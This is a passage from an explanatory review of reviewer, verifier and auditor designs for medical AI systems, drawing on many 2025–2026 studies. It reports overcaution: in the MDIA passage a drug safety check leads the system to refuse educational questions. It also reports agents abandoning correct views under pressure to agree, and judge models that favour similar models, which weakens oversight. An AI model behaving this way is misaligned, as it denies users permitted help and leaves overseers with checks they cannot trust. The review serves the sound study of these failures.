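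The new confidence was also no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It fell slightly, from 0.574 to 0.556. A doctor using these figures to decide which answers to check would do little better than by picking at random.

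With four specialists, verification can change the answer by changing the weight of each vote. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points, which is only five questions. Even if those were the only five answers whose correctness changed, chance alone would move all five in the same direction about one time in 16. On 250 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, verification lowered the four specialists' score from 117 right answers to 110. Over both sets, the system therefore got two fewer questions right with verification than without it.

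Martinez attributes the loss to answers that are consistent but wrong. The Indian questions are short and mostly test recall of facts, and a model that gets a fact wrong can repeat the same error. Its confidence then stays high, and it can outvote specialists whose answers were correct but whose explanations were less consistent.

Verification improved calibration more dependably. Adding it to the four specialists reduced calibration error by 73% on the licensing questions and 59% on the entrance-exam questions. But the full system needs about 16 times as many model calls as one specialist, and Martinez acknowledges that nobody has compared the system with a single model that uses the same amount of computation to generate repeated answers.

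### Peer review against voting

*Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares review with voting, the obvious alternative when several models answer the same question. It uses five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In the review method, each model reasons through a medical question and answers it, then scores all the answers, including its own, from 0 to 5 for correctness and quality of reasoning. The system adopts the answer with the best combined score.

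Zhan and colleagues tried all 26 combinations of two to five models on three sets of medical questions. The best combination under peer review averaged 82.0%. The best under majority voting reached about 78.9%, and the best single model, GPT-oss-20B, reached 77.7%. These figures somewhat favour both team methods, because the researchers chose the best combinations after seeing the test results.

Comparing the same models under both methods avoids that problem. With all five models, peer review scored 81.4% and voting scored 75.4%. Voting did worse than GPT-oss-20B alone, probably because it gave the weakest model, which was right only 43.7% of the time, the same weight as the strongest. Peer review can favor a good answer from one model over a poor answer from three.

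The reviewers were reasonably good at recognising the stronger models. Average peer scores closely tracked accuracy, although Phi-4 received a higher average score (4.4) than the slightly more accurate GPT-oss-20B (4.1). The wording of the reviewing instructions made little difference to accuracy, with a standard deviation across three versions of at most 0.7 points for any combination.

Stopping models from scoring their own answers didn't help much. The best combination rose from 82.0% to 82.1%, while several groups without GPT-oss-20B lost about three points. This may be because a strong model's answer then depends entirely on scores from weaker ones.

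Peer review can only choose among existing answers, so it can't help when every model is wrong. It also takes more calls than voting. With five models, peer review takes 30 calls, five to answer and 25 to score the answers, while voting takes five. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge the extra calls but didn't test voting with 30 calls, such as six answers from each model. They also broke ties, which occurred in about 15% of cases, by taking whichever answer came first.

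Even so, this result is more encouraging than those from the experiments on maths problems, where small models always did worse when they reviewed their own work than with repeated sampling. Here most of the scores came from other models, as in the better-performing NOHARM teams. A test with equal compute would show how much of the six-point advantage comes from judging the reasoning and how much from making more calls.

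### Reviewing exam questions instead of patients

A critic produced one of the clearest improvements in writing medical exam questions, a task that only resembles clinical work. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 model to turn published case reports into these questions. A generator agent writes a series of three to six questions that follow the patient from arrival to long-term care. A critic agent, also running on o3, checks whether they are accurate and difficult enough, and sends faulty ones back with comments. The system discards any series that still fails after ten rounds.

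In an experiment using 200 case reports, physicians accepted 84.5% of the generator's questions without the critic and 93.0% with it, compared with 92.5% of questions written by physicians. The critic also reduced the share of questions that three older models could all answer from 16.5% to 5.5%. It raised the cost from $35 to $222 per 100 case reports, still far below the $4,534 for physicians.

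The critic removed 55% of the errors, more than twice the share that RiskAgent's reviewer removed from final answers to qualitative questions. But an exam question is easier to review than a treatment decision. The case report already contains the diagnosis, the treatment and what happened next, so the right answer is known before the question is written. If a question is ambiguous, the generator can reword it, add a test result or ask about something else. A doctor can't change the facts of a patient's case to make it clearer, and discarding the hardest cases would defeat the purpose.

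To build the full LiveClin benchmark, the generator and critic turned 2,150 case reports into 2,092 sets of questions. A judge agent then cut these to 1,869 before physicians reviewed them. In the ablation, physicians accepted 98.4% of the questions that the judge approved. A benchmark can discard the questions its judge rejects, but a clinical system that reached such a figure by rejecting patients would have to send them to someone else.

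*VeriSim* (2026) describes a similar advantage in a system where a language model plays a patient so that researchers can test medical AI. Without a verifier, 24.2% of the simulated patient's responses contained invented symptoms. A verifier working from a prompt reduced this to 17.8%, and one that could also consult a database of medical terms reduced it to 6.7%. Here, too, the designers know the patient's illness because they chose it.

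### When an ablation removes the people too

Removing several safeguards at once makes it impossible to tell which one helped. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps experts write clinical guidelines by finding studies, extracting their results and drafting recommendations. At several steps, two agents do the same work separately. An AI reviewer that follows fixed rules compares their outputs and calls in a human expert when the outputs differ. Experts can also step in unprompted, with help from an assistant agent.

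The ablation removed the reviewer, the assistant, the human experts and the second agent together, leaving one GPT-4.1 agent at each step. Performance on 12 sets of material from British eye-care guidelines fell sharply:

| Task | Full system | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found after screening | 88.85% | 79.80% |
| Selected studies that were relevant | 84.60% | 66.09% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98.02% | 85.30% |
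| Ratings of the evidence that matched the original | 86.06% | 68.78% |
| Recommendations fully consistent with the original | 83.33% | 50.00% |

The last row shows a fall from 10 recommendations to 6. Lin and colleagues conclude that collaboration guided by the reviewer is critical. The results support collaboration, but they can't show that the AI reviewer was necessary. Experts verified 22.69% of the extraction tasks, and they would also have corrected some errors if they had checked the same number of items chosen at random. The researchers could have isolated the reviewer's effect by keeping the experts' time fixed and comparing the reviewer's choice of items with a random choice.

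In the eye-care test, every remaining extraction error was a missing number. The reviewer flags only mismatches between the two agents, so it can't catch a number that both leave out. In 20 sets of material from four other specialties, the full system omitted 18.87% of the data. Its accuracy there was 81.13%, lower than the single agent's accuracy on eye care without a reviewer or an expert.

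## Why reviewers repeat the errors they are meant to catch

GUIDE's reviewer looked only for differences between the two agents' outputs, so it could not catch a number that both had left out. Other reviewers similarly miss errors when they make the same mistake as the agents they are checking. A final accuracy score can't show how this happens, so *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents wrote to each other before they settled on an answer.

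The MedAgentAudit method covers six medical multi-agent systems, including MedAgents and MDAgents. Each system answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, three with text questions and three with questions about medical images. The researchers ran each system with four models for each kind of question, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for a total of 14,400 cases. The same model played every agent in a case.

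### Auditing the conversation

Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs to find out what goes wrong in these conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled the failures in 720 of them, with access to the correct answers, and two clinical experts merged its labels into ten types. Two experts then read another 360 logs separately and found no failure outside these types. Their agreement on which failures had occurred averaged 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the types came from a model's labels, they may leave out failures that the model tends to miss.

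Gemini 3 Flash then served as the auditor. At fixed steps in each system, such as the first reading, the review and the final decision, it received the case, the relevant part of the conversation and a question about one type of failure. One question was whether an agent's observations matched the patient's details and the image. The agents never saw its verdicts, so the audit did not affect their answers.

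The table shows how often the auditor found each failure at least once in a case. Experts later checked 20 of its flags for each type, and the last column shows how many they upheld.

| Failure | Share of cases | Flags upheld, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reports something the record or image doesn't support | 16.63% | 13 |
| An agent ignores the image or text it should use | 4.59% | 17 |
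| The system recruits the wrong specialists | 22.71% | 19 |
| A specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | 12 |
| An agent repeats an initial view without adding anything | 98.42% | 17 |
| Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
| The system drops a correct minority view | 5.11% | 14 |
| The system trusts a role instead of checking the evidence | 28.76% | 13 |
| The system merges contradictory reasons | 5.48% | 17 |
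| The system changes its view between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |

Each rate covers only the cases in which that failure could occur. MDAgents, for instance, gave about 80% of its questions to a single agent, so those questions had no conversation to audit.

The discussion barely improved accuracy. Across all the questions, the models working alone were right 73.7% of the time. Five of the systems scored between 73.3% and 74.3%, and HealthcareAgent scored 70.2%. The researchers had told the single models to answer directly and concisely, so the systems made many more model calls for about the same result.

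Some individual scores changed more than these averages, in both directions. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 77 of 100 questions about research abstracts on its own, but only 67 to 72 when used in the six systems. On one set of radiology questions, a system called ColaCare raised the score of Qwen3-VL, a small open model, from 77 to 87. With only 100 questions in each comparison, chance could explain many of the differences. The fall in all six systems is more suggestive of a real effect, although the same pattern would appear if GPT-5.2's score on its own was lucky.

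HealthcareAgent is the system closest to a pipeline with a reviewer. One agent analyses the case, separate reviewers check it for ethical problems, emergency risks and medical errors, and a final agent writes the answer. Its poor score doesn't prove that such reviewers do harm, since its designers built it for consultations, and a check for ethical problems is of little use on an exam question.

### An error on its way to the final answer

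Unsupported observations usually entered the pipeline at the first reading. They appeared in 23% to 36% of cases in the three image datasets, but in 3.5% to 8.2% of cases in the text datasets.

One question was whether a photograph showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, which surrounds the inner ear. An agent running on Qwen3-VL correctly answered that it did, but described the post-mortem specimen as an operation in progress and mistook its white label for a surgical clamp. The agents never corrected this description, built their later discussion on it, and eventually all agreed on the wrong answer. A reviewer that checked only the first answer would have found nothing wrong. It would have had to compare the description with the photograph to catch the error.

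Agents seldom went back to the source in this way. In another case, they had to decide from a study abstract whether ultrasound makes it easier to insert a tube into the internal jugular vein, a large vein in the neck. Ultrasound had helped in 52 patients and made no difference in the other 188, so the right answer was "maybe". Three specialist agents answered "yes" because of the 52 patients it had helped. One of them, in the role of a radiologist, then reviewed the combined report. It repeated the same result and added general remarks about good practice, and the final answer was "yes".

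Review did change the outcome of a case about whether putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe is harder in a helicopter. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash first answered "no", because the success rates did not differ significantly. During review, it used the abstract to test this answer, rather than to defend an answer as the ultrasound reviewer had. It noted that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two in which the tube had gone into the oesophagus, and considered how long the procedure took and whether the study's question was about more than success rates. It changed its answer to "yes", which was correct and became the system's final answer.

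In many of the systems, an agent combines the opinions into a synthesis after discussion. Zhu and colleagues say this agent shows authority bias when it accepts a claim because of who made it, without checking it against the case. The auditor found authority bias in 35.30% of first syntheses, 63.23% of second syntheses and 68.75% of third syntheses.

### What the percentages measure

Repeating a correct view without adding to it counts as a failure, so the 98.42% figure is not an error rate for answers. MedAgents running on GPT-5.2 answered 93 of 100 medical licensing questions correctly, but the auditor flagged repetition in all 100.

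Zhu and colleagues counted cases in a way that also raises the figure. The auditor flagged 86.9% of the contributions it checked for repetition, and one flag was enough to count the whole case. If three agents each independently had an 86.9% chance of repeating themselves, at least one would do so in 99.8% of cases.

Less repetition did not go with better answers either. HealthcareAgent's reviewers repeated earlier views least often (in 69.7% of their contributions), but the system had the lowest accuracy, while ColaCare had one of the highest even though its agents repeated earlier views most often (95.8%). Because agents so often repeat earlier views, their agreement after a discussion is poor evidence that any of them checked the facts.

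The auditor makes mistakes too. Experts upheld 152 (76%) of its 200 flags and found 6 failures among 200 steps it had passed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it detects 96.5% of failures on average. But half the steps in their sample were ones the auditor had flagged, and half were ones it had passed. Most failures are much rarer in the full data than in this sample.

This matters most for unsupported observations. The auditor flagged 10.4% of the readings it checked. Experts upheld 13 of 20 flags and found failures in 2 of 20 readings that the auditor had passed. If those proportions held throughout, the auditor would catch failures in 6.8% of all readings and miss them in 9.0%, so it would detect only about 43% of failures. Two cases in 20 are too few for a firm estimate, but the true rate of unsupported observations could be well above the reported one.

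For authority bias, the correction would instead lower the overall rate, from 28.76% of cases to about 19%, because experts upheld 13 of 20 flags and found no missed cases. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about what counted as authority bias.

Authority bias may also rise from round to round because the later rounds contain harder cases. The systems seldom began a new round once their agents agreed, so the three percentages come from 4,802, 310 and 96 syntheses. The 96 are the cases on which the agents had most trouble agreeing, and they may have been more prone to authority bias from the start. The share of questions with images doesn't explain the rise, since it was about half in every round. Following the same cases through all three rounds would separate the effect of discussion from that of difficulty. The difference between the second and third rounds is small enough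 that it could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much harm these failures do, because Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the flagged cases ended in wrong answers.

Most of the audited systems are discussion panels, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that agents with tools may fail in other ways. An early misreading can do the same damage in RiskAgent because every later step depends on the values the executor extracts. A reviewer that replies RIGHT without opening the record is much like a panel agent that repeats an earlier view. But RiskAgent has no majority to outvote a correct agent and no senior specialist to defer to, so the rates for those failures don't apply to it directly.

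### Reading the summary instead of the record

Each time one agent passes a conclusion to another, some of the evidence behind it can be lost. Suppose the executor enters "no" for atrial fibrillation in the record of the woman with COPD. An agent that receives only this entry can't tell whether her letters rule the condition out, don't mention it, or mention it in a sentence that the executor missed. An agent that receives only the final result, "DECAF score 3", can't see the "no" either.

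According to Zhu and colleagues, many of the important errors arise at these handovers, where reuse makes unsupported findings seem more plausible and summaries obscure disagreements. In one case, three agents had to identify which group of lymph nodes counts as distant in oesophageal cancer. They chose the same option but used incompatible rules for classifying the nodes. The agent that combined their views dismissed this conflict as a difference in terminology. Its summary therefore showed the three specialists in agreement, and the final answer was wrong.

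The auditor found that the system had merged contradictory reasons in 3.39% of first syntheses, 53.23% of second and 69.79% of third. These percentages come from the same shrinking set of cases as those for authority bias, so they don't prove that each handover makes the problem worse.

Giving every agent the record would help only if the agents used it. One question asked whether a component marked in a diagram gives amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit, its typical staining. An agent that had the diagram answered with a general fact about amyloid and never mentioned the marked component. Its answer was wrong, and every other agent agreed with it. The auditor found this kind of neglect in 16.26% of cases in that dataset. The audit did not test the same reviewer with the full record and then with only a summary, so it does not show how much access to the record helps.

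### Deference to a senior-sounding agent

In the audited systems, an agent called a radiologist uses the same model as the other agents but has a different label. Its answer deserves extra weight only if the label makes the model read images better.

In one case from the audit, three agents looked at a CT scan of the pelvis. Two of them kept to the same answer, but the synthesis followed the third, which was labelled a radiologist. In another case, the radiologist agent correctly saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, while the cardiologist and internist agents called them normal. The synthesis acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but still followed the majority. Giving radiologist agents more weight would have corrected the answer on the brain scan but strengthened the deference to the radiologist on the pelvic scan. The system didn't look at the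 scan again to settle the disagreement in either case.

Deference varied greatly between models. On text questions, the auditor found it in 3.1% of cases with GPT-5.2 and in 34.0% with the small model Qwen3-8B. It was more common with images, at 22.6% for GPT-5.2. This may be because a model that can't judge an image well must rely mostly on the role of the agent describing it. The definition of deference also covers a preference for long answers full of jargon, but the audit doesn't give a separate rate.

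Some pipelines include instructions to defer. TAO's final agent, for example, is told to weigh opinions partly by the tier they come from. In RiskAgent, a validated calculator could also encourage deference by making a score look trustworthy even when one of the input values is wrong.

### Pressure to agree

Agents can also give up a correct view because others disagree. In one case, three specialist agents running on GPT-5.2 read the same study to decide whether cancer operations go worse in July, when new doctors start work in US hospitals. They answered "maybe", "yes" and "no". In the next round all three answered "maybe", although they cited the same findings as before. The right answer was "no", so one agent had dropped the correct answer without any new evidence against it. Fang and colleagues found that models often abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice, which suggests that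 such reversals are not unusual.

The auditor found that the system dropped a correct minority view in 5.11% of all cases. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the system adopted a correct minority view, so this rate doesn't show how likely such a view is to be kept. If the system had adopted one in another 20% of cases, discussion would have done much more good than harm.

This failure can explain only some of the errors. ColaCare, MedAgents and MAC (in which agents debate until a supervisor declares a consensus) gave 1,871 wrong answers between them. The auditor found a dropped minority view in 375 of their cases. Even if all 375 ended in wrong answers, they would account for only 20% of the errors. Some agents may have changed their answers before the synthesis, when the auditor wasn't checking for this. But in many of the remaining cases, probably no agent had the right answer to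 begin with.

### Shared training and shared errors

MAC's results also suggest that many errors are present from the first round. The system gave 615 wrong answers in 2,395 cases, but its supervisor asked for a second round in only 235 cases. At least 380 of the wrong answers (62%) therefore came from cases in which the supervisor declared a consensus in the first round.

Agents that run on the same model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Three agents running on Qwen3-8B, in the roles of a paediatrician, a geneticist and a specialist in newborns, considered a baby who was well at birth but began vomiting and having seizures after starting on baby foods. All three diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk, and assumed that baby foods had introduced lactose into the diet. But babies get lactose from milk in their first days, so galactosaemia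 should have made this baby ill much earlier. The correct diagnosis was an intolerance of fructose, the sugar in fruit. A fourth copy of the model then combined the opinions and treated their agreement as support for galactosaemia.

Even a reviewer that runs on a different model from the decider may repeat its error, because different models share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

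Shared training is only one possible reason two models appear to make the same errors. Some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone, and two models will also seem to share an error if both are right and the answer key is wrong. Models can therefore agree on answers marked wrong more often than random choice would predict, even without shared training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what such overlap does to a model that judges another's answers. They measured how similar two models are by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

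similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, then:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree on 52% by chance. If they agree on 76%, they exceed chance by 24 points out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.5. This calculation uses only the options the models chose. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability each model gave to every option.

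Researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But when the questions were multiple-choice, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate in its written answers than on multiple choice, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least half of the smaller model's wrong answers.

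The same bias may affect MedAgentAudit, because Gemini 3 Flash was both the auditor and one of the models under audit. Working alone, it answered 81.7% of the image questions correctly, and another model, GLM-4.6V, answered 83.1%. But the auditor found unsupported observations in 8.4% of image cases when the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and in 33.8% when they ran on GLM-4.6V. GLM-4.6V may describe images less accurately, or the auditor may have misread some images in the same way as the agents running on its own model and so missed their errors. Having another model audit the same conversations would help settle this.

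### How far a different model helps

A reviewer that shares some of the decider's errors can still be useful. Suppose a different model reviews 100 of the decider's wrong answers by solving each question itself, and gets 50 of them wrong too. At the 60% rate of agreement between wrong answers, it would repeat the decider's answer in 30 cases and miss the error. In another 20 it would object but propose a different wrong answer, and in the remaining 50 it would give the right one. It could therefore flag 70 errors and correct 50 of them, while a reviewer that always repeated the decider's answers would flag none.

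The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer gets 50 wrong. If it also failed on 80 of the 100 questions, it would let 48 errors pass and could repair only 20.

Choosing a model from another company reduces the overlap in errors only modestly. In the comparison of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In the larger set, the difference was about 7 points, and models built on the same architecture agreed about 8 points more often. Models from different companies can also make nearly the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

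*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger overlap in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with correlation r between each pair, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by:

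(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlation is 0.2. Medical reviewers may do better because the answer to a question about a patient's past is often in the record, whereas an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies measured how often a medical reviewer repeats the errors of a particular decider. The best clinical evidence that using a different model as the reviewer helps is the NOHARM experiment, in which reviewers did better when they checked another model's work. MedAgentAudit provides no evidence on this because its systems never mixed models.

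The reliability of a review also depends on how strong the reviewer is relative to the decider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tested a judge that used its own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted the errors they shared with it. It underrated stronger models because it marked them wrong on questions that they got right and it got wrong. A reviewer that works this way will raise many false alarms if it is weaker than the decider.

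Before choosing a reviewer, a hospital can measure how much each candidate model's errors overlap with the decider's. It would collect cases the decider got wrong, have each candidate work through them from the original records, and count how often the candidate made the same mistake. It would also need cases the decider got right, to count false alarms. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so the results would not hold for long.

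## Checks that use program code, guidelines and outside records

A check that doesn't rely on a second model's judgement can catch some of the errors that a reviewer model shares with the decider. For example, a program can reject an impossible laboratory value, and a drug database may list an interaction that the decider missed. RiskAgent's schema and calculators already provide some checks of this kind, and other systems go further.

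All these checks still depend on a language model for something. The table starts with the ones that depend on it least.

| Check | What it adds | What a model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and range checks | Permitted units, options and limits | Choose the right value among the permitted ones |
| Calculators and staging rules in code | Exact thresholds and arithmetic | Read the patient's values from the record |
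| Drug and allergy databases | Known allergies, interactions and contraindications (reasons not to use a drug) | Name the drug and identify the patient's conditions |
| Retrieved guidelines | Current recommendations | Find the right passage and apply it |
| Web search | Recent facts, such as the withdrawal of a drug | Decide what to search for, judge the sources and interpret them |

### An error that code catches and one that it passes

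Doctors stage multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, from the levels of two blood proteins. A patient is in stage I if beta-2 microglobulin is below 3.5 mg/L and albumin is at least 3.5 g/dL, in stage III if beta-2 microglobulin is 5.5 mg/L or more, and in stage II otherwise. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about patients' records and has this rule and three other scores coded into it.

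Suppose a patient's beta-2 microglobulin is 3.1 mg/L at diagnosis and her albumin is 31 g/L, or 3.1 g/dL. She is in stage II. If the executor enters 31 without converting the units, the calculator returns stage I, because 31 is above the cutoff of 3.5 g/dL. A range check catches this error, since an albumin level of 31 g/dL is impossible.

Now suppose her beta-2 microglobulin was 6.0 mg/L at diagnosis, which is stage III. After treatment it was 3.1 mg/L and her albumin was 3.8 g/dL. The stage depends on the values at diagnosis, but the executor enters the later ones. Both later values are plausible and in the right units, so they pass the range check, and the calculator returns stage I. A further rule could compare the dates of the blood test and the diagnosis, but someone would have to think of writing it, and the executor would have to extract both dates correctly.

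Removing all four calculators changed the system's agreement with experts by no more than 0.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence about how useful the calculators are for staging, because 379 of the 469 test questions were about single facts or events over time.

Code is also good at checking whether the parts of a document agree. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes PROVE, a system that uses code to check counts, percentages and denominators in clinical trial reports. A language model can look up the trial's analysis plan and propose items for review, but code or a person decides whether something is wrong.

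### Rules that choose the guideline path

Many treatment guidelines are decision trees, so code can follow them once it has the facts about a patient. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system called MedDEx that works this way. A language model reads the record and writes the treatment plan, and code makes the decisions in between. For lung cancer, there are four steps:

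1. The model fills in a list of facts, such as the type of tumour, its mutations, previous treatment, and any evidence of spread.
2. Code calculates the stage, which combines the tumour's size and local growth (T), the affected lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M).
3. Code checks the entry conditions for nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order and picks the first one that fits.
4. The model writes a plan using the guideline text for that scenario.

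In one case, surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. The model recorded these facts and the code calculated the stage as T1bN1M0. The cancer had not spread to distant sites, so the code skipped the five scenarios for metastatic disease and chose the scenario for treatment after surgery. The model then recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, as the patient's doctor had. An older system, LCAgent, also chooses the scenario by rules, but its model missed the affected lymph node and the system got the stage wrong.

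Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with systems that leave the guideline decisions to the model. These included MedAgents, MDAgents and DermAgent, which has a planner, an executor and a critic. Every system had access to the same guidelines. The table gives results with the small model Qwen3-8B, on scales from 0 to 100.

| System | Multiple-choice questions | Guideline conclusions | Exact cancer stage | Treatment plan |
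|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.8 | 83.2 | 3.4 | 49.6 |
| MedAgents | 69.4 | 77.2 | 10.9 | 47.7 |
| MDAgents | 66.0 | 78.6 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| DermAgent | 52.4 | 72.7 | 10.0 | 44.1 |
| MedDEx | 69.7 | 96.3 | 31.9 | 55.8 |

MedDEx barely led on the multiple-choice questions, where several options can remain after the rules have run, but it needed only 2.0 model calls per question, compared with 20.7 for MedAgents. Its largest lead over the other systems in treatment decisions was on guideline conclusions, but the rules for that test came from the same decision trees as the correct answers. The result shows that code follows a known tree more faithfully than a small model does, but not that the tree is right for the patient.

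The last two columns come from 1,000 real lung cancer cases, with treatment recommendations judged against the treating clinicians' plans. DermAgent, whose roles most resemble RiskAgent's, did worse than a single model on every measure except staging. Lu and colleagues had to adapt it from skin images to text, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

### More reasoning did not replace the rules

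Lu and colleagues gave the model and the code the same patient facts and the correct stage, so that the test measured how well each followed the rules, not how well it read the record. Each then chose one of the nine scenarios. The table shows how often the choice matched the clinician's plan.

| Who chose the scenario | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model with only the list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model with the entry rules as well | 59.5% |
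| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| The same, taking the most common of five answers | 36.1% |
| Code | 79.9% |

The written rules helped the model a great deal, but longer reasoning and repeated answers did not. Nearly all of the remaining gap between the model and the code came from patients with metastatic disease, for whom the code agreed with clinicians 86.8% of the time and the model at best 52.1%. Decisions for these patients require several checks in the right order, including mutations, earlier treatment and whether the cancer has progressed. For other patients, the code agreed with clinicians 73.5% of the time and the model about 69%.

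Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model might follow nine short rules without difficulty. The advantage of code would then be that it costs little and is easy to check.

The code's choices also depended on the quality of the facts it received. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the full system chose the same scenario as the clinician 67.0% of the time, but this fell to 24.7% when the same rules used a free-text summary and a stage the model had predicted. Missing or uncertain facts can cause problems too. MedDEx counts only confirmed distant spread, so it could still choose a guideline for localised cancer if a note mentioned a possible liver metastasis. A safer system would request another scan first.

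Using the wrong edition of a guideline can also change the treatment. MedDEx applies the eighth edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer's staging rules, under which a 6 cm lung tumour is T3. Under the seventh edition, which *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026) reproduces, the same tumour is T2 if it has no other relevant features. If the patient has no affected lymph nodes or distant spread, MedDEx would classify a T3 tumour as potentially resectable and a T2 tumour as resectable, and the two categories have different guidelines. A program with the seventh edition's thresholds would run normally but select the wrong guideline.

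Two AI coding assistants, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote MedDEx's rules. Lu and colleagues checked the code against the guidelines and ran example cases, but they acknowledge that this isn't independent clinical validation. Such validation would be useful because a faulty rule gives the same wrong result for every patient it applies to, and Krohn-Grimberghe found coding errors in MedCalc-Bench's calculators.

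### Drug databases and allergy lists

Some prescribing errors can be detected without medical judgement. In 137 cases in *RxEval* (2026), two Gemini models chose a drug on the patient's allergy list. When the researchers repeated the list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided the error in 117 of those cases, so these errors apparently came from failing to use the list rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. A program can reliably check every prescription against the list, although it needs a table of related drugs to flag amoxicillin for a patient who is allergic to penicillin.

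Interactions and contraindications require a larger database. *RxSafeBench* (2025) assembled one with 28,781 drug interactions and 6,725 contraindications, and used it to test models in simulated consultations. The models had the most trouble when the patient's words only implied a risk. A database alone doesn't solve that problem. If a patient mentions that her baby is due in May, an agent has to record that she is pregnant before a program can look up which drugs to avoid.

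Checks on drugs can cause false alarms as well. *MDIA* (2026) describes a safety check that compares each drug with the patient's condition before the system writes a document, such as a leaflet. It is meant to stop potentially dangerous advice, such as taking loperamide for diarrhoea with a fever. When the developers applied the check to every kind of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points in a test on 50 samples. The system had begun refusing to answer educational questions or to correct misinformation that mentioned drugs.

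A drug can also pass a database check and still be a poor suggestion. In *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used five GPT-4o agents to improve order sets, the ready-made lists from which doctors order drugs and tests for a condition. A medication-verification agent looks up each drug's class in RxNav, a US government database, and searches the web to confirm that the drug is still on the market.

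Three physicians rated 96 of the system's suggestions. They found no invented facts and rated 54% as highly accurate, but only 19% as highly useful. RxNav doesn't show whether a particular hospital needs another painkiller on its list. The researchers didn't test the system without the medication-verification agent, so the agent's contribution is unknown.

### Guidelines in the prompt

Moll and colleagues' myeloma system also has a library of 42 written instruction modules. These include instructions for judging whether a patient is eligible for a treatment and a rule that a record of treatment given overrides an earlier plan. The system selects about seven modules for each question and then searches the patient's documents.

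This library helped much more than the calculators did. The full system agreed with experts on 80.1% of questions, and removing the library lowered that by 3.0 points. A simpler system that searched the record repeatedly rose from 75.7% to 79.0% with the same library. In a comparison of only ten patients with the longest records, however, the library raised the simpler system's score by just 1.5 points, and the full system scored 10.3 points higher than the simpler system with the library.

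Searches that missed evidence were a common cause of unsupported answers. In a sample of 96 answers, 18 had no support in the documents they cited, and in 83% of those the search had missed a relevant document. The system's mistakes were more serious than the experts' disagreements. In one run, 33 of its 57 errors could have changed a clinical decision, compared with 12 of 64 disagreements between experts.

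A model may answer from memory even when it has retrieved the right guideline. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) replaced retrieved evidence with irrelevant text. A model trained only to produce correct answers lost just 5.18 points of accuracy, so it had hardly been using the evidence. A version trained to rely on evidence lost 16.62 points. A guideline citation is therefore weak proof that the reviewer checked the answer against it.

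Retrieved text can also push a reviewer towards the wrong verdict. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) measures this by comparing the probability that a model gives to the true verdict under three conditions:

recovery = (p_R − p_C) / (p_G − p_C)

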